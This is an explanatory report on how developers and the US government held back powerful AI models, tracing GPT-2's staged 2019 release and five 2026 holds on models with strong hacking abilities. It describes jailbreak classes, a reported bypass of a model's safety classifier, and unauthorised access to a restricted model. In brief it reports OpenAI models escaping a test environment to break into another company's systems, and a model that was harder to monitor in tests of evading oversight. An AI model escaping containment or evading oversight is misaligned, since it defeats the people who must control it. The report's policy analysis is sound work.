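# When a security review of an AI model becomes a lasting restriction on access

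## What separates a security review from an access restriction

AI developers usually release a new model soon after training and testing it. Sometimes a developer, or a government with authority over the developer, withholds a finished model from the public because it could help people break into computer systems, build weapons or spread false news. Some of these delays are security reviews, in which staff look for particular problems, fix them and then release the model. Others have no planned end. At first the two look the same from outside, because in both cases the public cannot use the model and the stated reason is safety. The difference began to matter in practice in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading US developers, both had to limit the release of their most powerful models, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July.

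An announcement does not always make clear whether a delay is a security review or a lasting restriction. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding security flaws. The company said it had no plan to release this model to everyone, but that it wanted its users to have models of the same class eventually, once it had better safeguards. A reader could fairly have called this a permanent block on one model or a temporary delay for the whole class.

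### Terms

A *hold* is any period in which a finished model is kept from some or all users, whatever the reason, including after a developer releases and then withdraws it. A *pre-release security review* is a hold meant to find and fix stated problems and then end. An *access restriction* is a rule, with no set end, on who may use a model or for what. *General availability* means release to any paying or registered user, without individual approval.

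*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from systems that nobody outside the developer can use to systems whose every component anyone can download. One level is staged release, in which the developer opens a system gradually over a predetermined time and uses the intervals to study possible harms and watch for misuse. Solaiman found no standard length for the stages and noted that serious research on social effects takes weeks, months and sometimes years. The length of a hold is therefore weak evidence of whether it is a review or a restriction, since a six-month hold may be a slow review and a two-week hold may be the start of a restriction.

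Many holds are partial. Under *trusted access*, vetted users get a model, or abilities of a model, that the public does not. Developers do this because much of what a strong model can do is *dual-use*, meaning useful for both protection and attack, or for both civilian and military ends. A security engineer trying to repair a program and a thief trying to exploit it may send the model the same request. On 6 October 2026, Anthropic expanded its programme for security professionals, which now has three tiers of access.

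Trusted access also means that a single model can be released and restricted at the same time. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Both run on the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 lacks some of the safeguards. The launch ended the hold on models of this class for most purposes, but still restricted who may use the strongest hacking abilities. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the company had no clear timeline for wider trusted access. It makes more sense to ask whether a particular ability is under review or restricted, and for whom, than to ask this about the whole model.

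### Two kinds of vulnerability

A promise to hold a model until "vulnerabilities" are fixed can refer to two separate things.

One reason to hold back a model is that the world's software has flaws. Operating systems, browsers and banking programs all contain mistakes that an attacker can use, and a model that reads code well can find them quickly. Some are *zero-day* flaws, which the software's developers do not yet know about. Mythos Preview found one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Nothing is wrong with the model in such a case. The hold gives maintainers time to write and distribute repairs, or patches, before attackers get an equally capable tool.

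The other is weaknesses in the model's own safeguards. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests. They also add *safety classifiers*, smaller automated systems that check requests and answers and block those that look harmful. A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Jailbreaks differ a good deal in what they give an attacker, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sorts them by how far they reach:

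- A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests that are probably harmless and that the developer blocks as a safety margin.
- A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour.
- A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours.

Flaws in a model's safeguards and flaws in other people's software have to be repaired by different people. A developer can retrain its own classifier, as Anthropic did in June 2026 after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. By Anthropic's account, the new classifier blocked that technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also stopped more harmless coding requests. No AI developer can patch everyone else's software in this way. An update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 22 May, estimated that the company had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, and that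 75 of them had patches by then. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

A hold can involve both kinds of repair even if its end depends on only one. Partners were using Mythos Preview to patch software throughout the spring of 2026, but Anthropic's stated condition for releasing models of that class concerned safeguards. The company did not say that any share of the software flaws had to be repaired first, so the number of patches did not show how close those models were to release.

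Neither jailbreaks nor software vulnerabilities are likely to be eliminated. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, from June 2026, said that probably no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. Programmers also keep making mistakes in new software. A hold that lasts until no vulnerability remains is therefore an indefinite block. A review needs a narrower target, such as one reported technique, a level of severity or a list of patches. Severity is hard to use so far because, according to Anthropic, the industry had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is at the end of June 2026.

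### Five questions to ask of a hold

The following questions separate the two kinds of hold better than the label that a company or an agency chooses.

1. *What finding justifies it?* A review starts from something that other people can check, such as a test result or a demonstrated jailbreak. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off foreign nationals from two models, Anthropic said that the letter contained no specific details of the security concern. If nobody states the problem, nobody can show that it is gone.

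2. *What fact would end it?* This fact is the *exit condition*. "The classifier blocks the reported technique in government tests" is a condition that two parties can verify. "When the model is safe" leaves everything to the judge. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, made general access depend on "highly robust safeguards" that, to the company's knowledge, no developer yet had. One week later Anthropic launched Fable 5 and called its safeguards robust enough. The condition was genuine, but the announcement set no threshold, so readers could not have told how close the company was to meeting it.

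3. *Is there a date?* A hold may have a deadline for a decision. It may also rest on a rule with a *sunset clause*, a provision that ends the rule on a set date unless someone acts to renew it. Executive Order 14409, the US order of 2 June 2026 on voluntary government review, provides for early access of up to 30 days before broader release, according to Fortune (2026). Developers' own dates tend to be looser: later that month OpenAI promised general availability of its GPT-5.6 models "in the coming weeks". A date with no exit condition can push out a model whose problem remains. An exit condition with no date can drift for years.

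4. *What happens if the date passes and nobody has decided?* The answer is the *default rule*, and it is either release or continued hold. If the default is release, a reviewer who wants more time has to act and give a reason. If it is continued hold, the reviewer can extend the delay by doing nothing. Two reviews with the same 30-day limit can therefore work in opposite ways.

5. *Who decides, and can anyone challenge the decision?* A company that delays its own product is in a different position from a company under a government order. There are also proposals for a third party. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, suggested a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access to a model. Outside auditors could then publish unflattering results with less fear of losing that access.

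A hold is a review if it has a checkable finding, an exit condition and a date, even if it runs late, and a restriction if it has none of these, even if an agency calls it a review. Most real holds have some of these features but not others, and the features can change during the hold, as they did in the best-known early case.

### An early example: GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019) presented GPT-2, a model trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word in a text. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. It could write coherent paragraphs on many subjects, though it sometimes needed several attempts. OpenAI feared that people would use it for misleading news articles, impersonation, spam and phishing. The company published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model,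 but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

OpenAI released the rest in stages. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, says that the intervals between releases gave time to weigh risks and benefits as the models grew. The table uses OpenAI's later parameter counts, which differ slightly from those in its first announcement.

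| 2019 | Version released | Versions still held | OpenAI's stated next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | All larger versions | Discuss the strategy publicly in six months |
| May | 355 million | 774 million and 1.5 billion, both shared with selected partners | Publish a fuller analysis at the six-month mark |
| August | 774 million | 1.5 billion | Release the full model in a few months, unless new evidence changed the plan |
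| November | 1.5 billion | None | None needed |

OpenAI withheld GPT-2 because of a forecast that it could be misused. It had samples of the model's writing but no record of anyone misusing it, and it called the decision an experiment that might prove wrong. Many researchers thought the decision was wrong. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described a largely negative reaction among academics who study language processing, some of whom saw nothing special in the model and suspected a bid for media attention. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) also reported that some people saw a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt.

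In February, OpenAI set no condition for ending the hold, and the only date it gave was for a discussion. In its May update, it listed factors it was weighing, including how soon others would replicate the model, evidence of real-world use and demand for beneficial uses, but it did not say what level of any of them would be enough to end the hold. At that point, the hold was more like a restriction than a review.

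This changed in August, when OpenAI planned to publish the full model within a few months but said that findings from a partner or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could alter the plan. Release was now the informal default, meaning the model would come out unless someone found a reason against it.

Four research organisations, including Cornell University and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, studied the model and reported back, but OpenAI alone made the decision. The February announcement gave outsiders an email address for discussion but no way to appeal. Outsiders could still build the model themselves, and by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated it. Jack Clark, who helped write the 2019 announcement, has since warned that powers given to governments are much harder to take back, writing that "Policy is a ratchet" in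 a retrospective quoted by Willison (2024).

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, the evidence was mixed. In a Cornell survey, readers gave its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already public, and OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. But Middlebury researchers had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's best detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, while in August the company had said a working system would likely need to catch 99.9% or more.

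So the hold ended with the original problem unsolved. OpenAI released the model because the last step seemed to add little danger, partly because the company was comparing it with a version it had published three months earlier. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* describes the staging as a way to buy time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. A hold like this can serve its purpose without fixing the problem, but then it can end only on a set date or when someone judges that it should.

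GPT-2's release was also irreversible, because anyone could download the model and keep it. A developer may have little control over when a model reaches that point. According to Solaiman, the files of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked in 2022, 12 days after Stability AI first offered the model on its own servers. A developer that keeps a model on its servers can still withdraw access later. For such models, *Staged release*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tentatively recommends a narrow first release to find and fix problems, which puts part of the review after the first users arrive.

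## Five AI models held back in 2026

Between April and September 2026, five finished AI models reached the public late, only in part, or not at all. Anthropic built three and OpenAI built two. The main worry in each case was hacking, whereas OpenAI had held back GPT-2 over concerns about misleading text. Each company chose one of the holds itself. The US government ordered two others and requested the fifth.

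### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and voluntarily limited access to selected partners. According to Willison (2026), writing the same day, Anthropic thought the model was so good at security research that the whole software industry needed time to prepare.

Partners got the model through Project Glasswing, a trusted access programme for defensive security work. Anthropic named eleven outside organisations as launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It extended access to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (developers measure use in tokens, which are word fragments), but set aside up to $100 million in credits to cover partners' work. It also pledged $4 million to open-source security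 organisations.

Some people outside the programme also gained access to Mythos. In late April, Anthropic said it was investigating the unauthorised access, after Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private online forum had got in.

That same week, the White House opposed Anthropic's proposal to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, for a total of around 120 organisations. The Wall Street Journal reported the opposition on 29 April, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). An administration official anonymously confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials were reportedly concerned about security and feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more companies without hindering the government's own use of the model.

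According to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), Anthropic replied that "Compute is not a constraint" and that it was still discussing additional partners with the government. Relations between the company and the government were already poor. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over military uses of its models. Agencies began testing Mythos anyway once they saw what it could do.

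The two reported reasons for a hold have different remedies. Better safeguards or stricter vetting can resolve a security concern. A shortage of computing power ends when the developer gets more servers, and security testing does not affect it. To the extent that officials wanted to protect their own access, the delay was rationing rather than a security review.

On 2 June, Anthropic opened Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, going well beyond the disputed plan. Anthropic said this followed several weeks of close work with its partners and the US government, but did not explain how the earlier objection had ended. The new group included power, water and healthcare organisations, and every member had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people.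 It also thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools, so even the larger programme reached very few of them.

Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general release, and when it launched Fable 5 nine weeks after the hold began, the strongest hacking abilities stayed restricted. In late November 2026 the newest Mythos model was still open only to vetted organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, although security teams and life scientists could now apply through standing verification programmes. The newest Mythos model shares an underlying model with Fable 5.2, the general-use version. In under eight months, a "gated research preview" for about 50 partners had become a regular product line with its own application process, which looks much more like an access restriction than an unfinished review.

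### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic released the two models on 9 June but limited Mythos 5 to a few Glasswing partners, so the company was already holding that model back when the government acted.

The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations had joined Anthropic in testing Fable 5's safeguards by attacking them for thousands of hours in total, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had also approved the launch, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The claim of approval comes only from Anthropic's side, but if it is right, passing one government review did not protect the model from a government hold three days later.

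At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placing both models under export controls, which require a company to get a government licence before sending certain technology abroad or sharing it with foreigners at home. The order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Because it took effect at once and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, the company switched both models off for everyone, including American customers, whom the order did not cover. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

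Accounts of the reason differ:

- Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to the copy of the letter that Reuters saw.
- Anthropic understood that the government was reacting to the jailbreak that Amazon researchers had reported. The administration's view was that Anthropic had not responded seriously to Amazon's concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).
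- Officials also worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported.

Each of these problems has a different remedy. A developer can respond to a jailbreak by improving its classifier, and it can remove a doubtful partner from its customer list. Keeping out foreign intelligence services would require some kind of identity check. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details, so an outsider could not have known which remedy would be enough.

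Anthropic complied but objected publicly. It argued that a narrow potential jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. On 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. The company's technical staff went to the Commerce Department the next day, and talks continued almost daily.

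The first change came on 26 June, when Lutnick wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress" and allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. Semafor counted more than 100 US institutions on the list, including major companies and government agencies. Foreign employees of these institutions and of Anthropic could also use the model. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable 5 remained unavailable.

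The more capable model, Mythos 5, thus came back first. That is odd if the jailbreak was the main problem, because Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, whose strong safeguards someone had partly bypassed. The order makes more sense if the government cared most about who was using the models, since officials can check a list of institutions in a way they cannot check the general public.

On 30 June, after 18 days, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick gave the terms in another letter seen by Reuters, which Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, described. Anthropic had agreed to:

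- look for security risks proactively and address them
- cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments.

Anthropic published its own, longer list of commitments. It promised selected government partners early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with company staff to help them test. It also promised to give quick notice of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, set aside computing power for government testing and research, and work with other developers on a shared voluntary standard.

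Most of these promises concern future conduct, so they do little to explain why Fable 5 was acceptable on 30 June but not on 12 June. The known technical change was the new classifier. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), it remained unclear what had satisfied the department, particularly on access by foreign nationals. The order concerned only foreign access, yet Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide and announced no nationality check.

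The end of the controls removed the licence requirement but did not immediately restore Mythos 5 to everyone who had been using it. By 30 June Anthropic had brought it back only for the US organisations approved on 26 June. It was still working with the government on access for other Glasswing partners, both American and foreign.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

While Fable 5 was still switched off, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit its next release, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Axios' source said officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick spoke to OpenAI's chief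 executive, Sam Altman, on 24 June and wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

On 26 June, OpenAI opened a limited preview of its flagship model, Sol, and two cheaper models in the same family, Terra and Luna. About 20 customers had approval at that point, according to an Associated Press story in AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). OpenAI told Roytburg and Nolan, in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026), that it sent names to the government and the government gave feedback. OpenAI described its participation as voluntary and said that a process like this should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from developers, businesses and cyber defenders.

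OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) rated the model below "Critical" for cybersecurity. Critical is the most dangerous class in the company's Preparedness Framework, an internal policy that ties safeguards to a model's level of risk. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and some of the components of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself.

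Besides the government's request, OpenAI gave another reason for a phased release, saying that its tests could not cover every way of using the model. During the preview, it planned to continue expert testing and find out how often the safeguards blocked legitimate work. A security review involves this kind of work, but OpenAI did not say what result would end the review.

OpenAI gave a rough date, "the coming weeks", and Altman told employees he hoped for release a "couple of weeks" after the preview. OpenAI began widening the preview globally on 7 July, according to 9to5Mac. General availability followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview opened, and covered ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the interface developers use to build on OpenAI's models.

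Smillie (2026) reported in *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.* that OpenAI said it had received a green light from US government leadership. Altman said the company had made "many changes" during the talks but did not describe them. The hold was short and ended roughly when OpenAI had said it would, but other developers could learn little from it about what the government would want from their own models.

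### GPT-6 Astra

The hold on Astra began well before its launch. In July, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, while it tightened its controls. In August, OpenAI told Axios that Astra might reach the Critical threshold and that it was slowing the release.

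It confirmed the rating on 1 September. Under the definition in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack against well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

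No earlier OpenAI model had received the rating. The company also described tests outside this definition, in which experts had Astra attack a hardened browser and operating system. The model found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks.

Under the framework, a Critical rating requires stronger safeguards during development and before launch, but it does not forbid release. OpenAI decided that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough to go ahead. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company did not give a pass mark for that test, so it is unclear how much improvement the release depended on.

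The government reviewed Astra first. Altman confirmed this in an interview for Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). He said the process was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it." The White House does not plan to publish its framework for such reviews, and the Axios report does not include the length or findings of the Astra review.

OpenAI began Astra's phased release on 3 September with organisations in Daybreak Access, its programme for vetted customers. Paying subscribers and developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged at launch that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and said this remained a research priority.

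Access widened quickly. Hall (2026) reported in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* that business customers and subscribers to the $100 and $200 monthly Pro plans started getting the model on 4 September. Subscribers to the $20 Plus plan got access later, with a limited allowance in two products, Work and Codex. Notebookcheck described a gradual rollout in which buying extra credits did not bring earlier access. At this stage, how soon customers got the model depended on their subscription plan, and OpenAI no longer vetted people individually for ordinary use.

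GPT-5.6 reached ordinary paying customers 13 days after its first limited release, and Astra reached them after one day. These figures are a poor comparison of the two holds because most of the wait for Astra came before its limited release. Outsiders can time a delay after a launch but depend on the developer for the length of an earlier one. An OpenAI spokesperson said only that Astra's release had slipped by "a certain number of weeks", according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*. Training was paused for some of that time, so not all of it was a hold on a finished model.

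At launch, OpenAI limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, including the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI declined to name the organisations. It said it would widen access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defensive security work, once it was confident that the model had "the right calibration", but it set no date. OpenAI accepted that the limits would also prevent some legitimate defensive work, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported.

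### The five questions applied to each hold

The two companies that chose to hold back their own models decided in advance to end the holds once they had stronger safeguards. Neither published a threshold for how strong they had to be, and each assessed its own safeguards.

The government did not publish conditions for lifting its holds while they were in force. According to an anonymous source, Lutnick wanted every relevant agency to approve GPT-5.6, but that would not tell a developer what to fix. The terms for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 became public only as the government lifted the controls.

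A stated condition did not make a hold shorter. The June export controls had neither a condition nor an end date, so they looked like a restriction by the test in the previous section, but they lasted 18 days. Anthropic's own hold had a condition, and the part covering the strongest hacking abilities was still in force in late November.

The table describes each hold at its start. The default rules are mostly inferences from how the holds worked, because nobody published one.

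| Model | What finding justified it? | What would end it? | Was there a date? | What if nobody decided? | Who decided, and who could object? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | The model had found thousands of serious software flaws | Better safeguards, with no threshold | No | Continued hold | Anthropic; the White House later opposed wider access |
| Claude Fable 5 | A reported jailbreak and fear of foreign military use; no details in the letter | Nothing stated | No | Continued hold | Commerce Department, by order; Anthropic objected and negotiated |
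| Claude Mythos 5 | Fear of foreign military use; reported concern about a partner's links to China | Nothing stated | No | Continued hold | Commerce Department, by order, on top of Anthropic's own limits |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | "Mythos-like" capability, according to an unnamed source | Government approval, on unpublished criteria | "In the coming weeks" | Unclear: OpenAI promised release but waited for approval | White House offices, by request; critics pointed to the lack of an appeal process |
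| GPT-6 Astra | Possible, later confirmed, Critical rating in OpenAI's own tests | Safeguards strong enough for a Critical model, in OpenAI's judgement | No | Continued hold | OpenAI, with a voluntary government review under an unpublished framework |

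## Three views of when a hold should end

In 2026, people who agreed that AI models could do serious damage to computer systems still disagreed about when a hold should end. Some wanted to set a date, after which the model would be released unless someone showed a reason to wait. Others wanted the hold to last until safeguards or defences were good enough, however long that took. Still others wanted part of the hold to be permanent, so that the public would get a version of the model with safeguards and only vetted users would get the rest.

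One company can act on more than one of these views. Between June and September 2026, OpenAI objected to open-ended government approval of its models, delayed Astra until it had stronger safeguards, and reserved Astra's most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers.

### Release on a date

Supporters of an end date for holds generally accept that officials may examine a powerful model before the public gets it, but they want the examination to be short and release to be the default.

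OpenAI took roughly this position when it limited access to GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It rejected such a process as a "long-term default" and said it was working with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases". Altman told employees that the company did not see a government-curated customer list as sustainable, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI did not propose a maximum number of days. An early draft of Executive Order 14409 allowed reviews of up to 90 days, but some industry officials pushed for as few as 14, according to Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order*.

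They argue first that delay hurts defenders. A hold keeps a model from people who follow the rules, including those who protect hospitals and banks, while attackers keep using the tools they already have. In SC Media's *Trump executive order on AI calls for voluntary 30-day review period*, Doc McConnell, head of policy at the security company Finite State, made this complaint about the executive order. He expected its secret benchmarks, nondisclosure rules and early-access pilots to make new models slower to reach people who could use them for defence immediately.

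Another argument concerns competition. President Trump postponed signing the order in May because he did not want to get in the way of the US lead over China, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). Many AI companies wanted a shorter review because models develop so quickly, according to a CNN report carried by KVIA. OpenAI's release dates support them. It released GPT-5.5 in late April and made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July, about eleven weeks later, so a 90-day review of GPT-5.5 would have lasted longer than GPT-5.5 was OpenAI's newest model. Daniel Lyons of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, went further in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (2026), arguing that mandatory vetting would do little for security and would harm innovation and competition.

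The last argument is that an official who can hold a model indefinitely can favour one company over another, which gives companies a reason to stay on good terms with that official. After the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded that developers now needed the government's permission to release a frontier model. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, pointed out that an executive order signed ten days before the June order had ruled out mandatory licensing. Its paper *The Fable Fiasco* called the action against Fable the very preclearance regime that the executive order had disclaimed. The worry extended to supporters of regulation such as Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who co-wrote a bill to regulate AI. According to AsiaOne, she objected that appointees were choosing who got new models "company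 by company", without law or oversight.

A deadline can pass while the problem remains. John Watters, chief executive of the security company iCOUNTER, told SC Media that 30 days was a reasonable start but that the bigger question was what reviewers were trying to learn. He wanted them to study how far a model would speed up real attacks, which takes more than technical tests. Klaas Meinke of the security company Hadrian thought 30 days was enough, because the risks fall into known categories and the tests are fairly simple once a framework exists. Both could be right about different models, because standard tests suit a model that resembles the last one but may miss an ability nobody thought to test for.

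Astra gives a rough idea of how long a harder case takes. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out a Critical rating. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September and began the release two days later. A 14-day limit from the first announcement would have expired before OpenAI finished its assessment, while a 30-day limit would have been just long enough.

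Supporters of an end date can reply that the review period should start only when a developer submits a model it considers ready, so that the developer's own testing doesn't count toward it. They can also point out that even if release is the default, a reviewer who finds a serious problem can still ask for an extension. If a model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can add safeguards or withdraw it after release.

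These replies depend on a reviewer who can find problems in time. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made this point about a proposal for mandatory testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models. Under the proposal, developers could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement's effectiveness would depend on CAISI's staff and tools. If CAISI were understaffed and fell behind, models could be released before it finished reviewing them.

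### Release on a condition

Supporters of a condition think that a developer should show a model to be safe enough before releasing it, and that its safety doesn't depend on the date. Crespo, in *Claude Mythos*, compared Anthropic's restraint in April 2026 with aviation, where manufacturers must meet strict certification and testing standards before they deploy a system at scale. Releasing a dangerous model too early may cause irreversible damage, whereas releasing it too late delays its use by some months.

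Anthropic held this view of Mythos-class models in the spring of 2026, when it tied general release to better safeguards and gave no date. It expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, and wanted to use its lead to let defenders adapt first. By early June its partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, and checking, reporting and patching them had become the slowest part of the work. Nobody could have known in April how long those repairs would take, which is a reason not to set a date in advance.

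Advocates of mandatory review also want a condition, but they do not want the developer to judge whether it has been met. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called in May for pre-release testing, mandatory standards and audits. In a statement from the group, he said that voluntary commitments would not be enough and that the country needed strong guardrails before release, "not just accountability when it breaks things". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI and Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, also told Roll Call that they wanted mandatory review. A mandatory standard sets a condition for ending a hold if a model that fails it must be held until it passes. An essay in Government Executive (2026) argued for involving an outsider because a decision to deploy a model with dangerous abilities should not rest on one developer's judgement.

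Critics answer that a vague condition lets a developer or an agency keep finding safeguards inadequate, or suddenly find them adequate when release becomes convenient. Anthropic's change of position between 2 and 9 June left it open to this criticism. Axios noted that the company made a public release less than three months after saying that no existing safeguards were adequate.

Anthropic published evidence for the change. It said that outside testers it had paid spent more than 1,000 hours looking for weaknesses without finding a universal jailbreak, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic said it aimed to make any remaining universal jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it could catch them before they were widely used. That target is sensible, but Anthropic had not stated it beforehand as the exit condition. Three days after the launch,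 the government ordered the model held, so it was evidently applying a different standard.

When a developer sets its own condition for ending a hold, commercial motives could lengthen the hold or shorten it. A scarce model attracts attention, and organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*. But a model on general release can earn much more, and Anthropic expected very high demand for Fable 5. Outsiders cannot tell from a hold's length alone whether commercial motives lengthened or shortened it.

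The best reply is to write the condition down beforehand and let someone else decide whether the developer has met it. OpenAI had done part of this with Astra. It first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, long before it had a model that might be Critical, so it did not improvise the threshold that triggered the delay. But OpenAI still decided for itself how strong the safeguards had to be.

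Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan for federal regulation published in August, would let a regulator decide when a hold should end. The regulator would set minimum safety standards using industry practice, the government's own technical analysis and independent research, and could never lower them. The government could also act in an emergency the standards did not cover, subject to prompt court review. The ban on lowering standards would protect them from commercial pressure, but the regulator could still raise them each time a model came close to passing, so a developer would need to know which version applied to its model.

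### Lasting tiers of access

The third view is that a developer should give each ability to people who can be trusted with it, and that the hold on everyone else need not end. An attacker's request can be hard to tell from a defender's. If the wording doesn't show which it is, the developer can look at who is asking.

In 2025, researchers proposed a version of this idea called *differential access*, in which developers arrange access so that defenders gain more than attackers from a model's hacking abilities. A developer first tests what the model can do, then chooses which defenders to help based on how securely they could use it and how many other people depend on them. It promotes weak abilities widely, puts identity checks and usage limits on stronger ones, and gives only a few defenders the most dangerous. Those few still get access because attackers may steal a similar model, build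 their own or download one that is only slightly weaker.

The theory does not require every tier to be permanent, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has presented its programme that way. In *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), OpenAI said it expected access to broaden as it got better at checking who its users are and what they do. But both companies have carried their tiers over from one model to the next.

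### How Trusted Access for Cyber works

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) described the model as its most capable for cybersecurity so far. In April, OpenAI added higher tiers, with stricter identity checks for stronger abilities. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this attempt to reach many verified defenders with Anthropic's small group of Mythos partners.

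The process in May 2026 went as follows:

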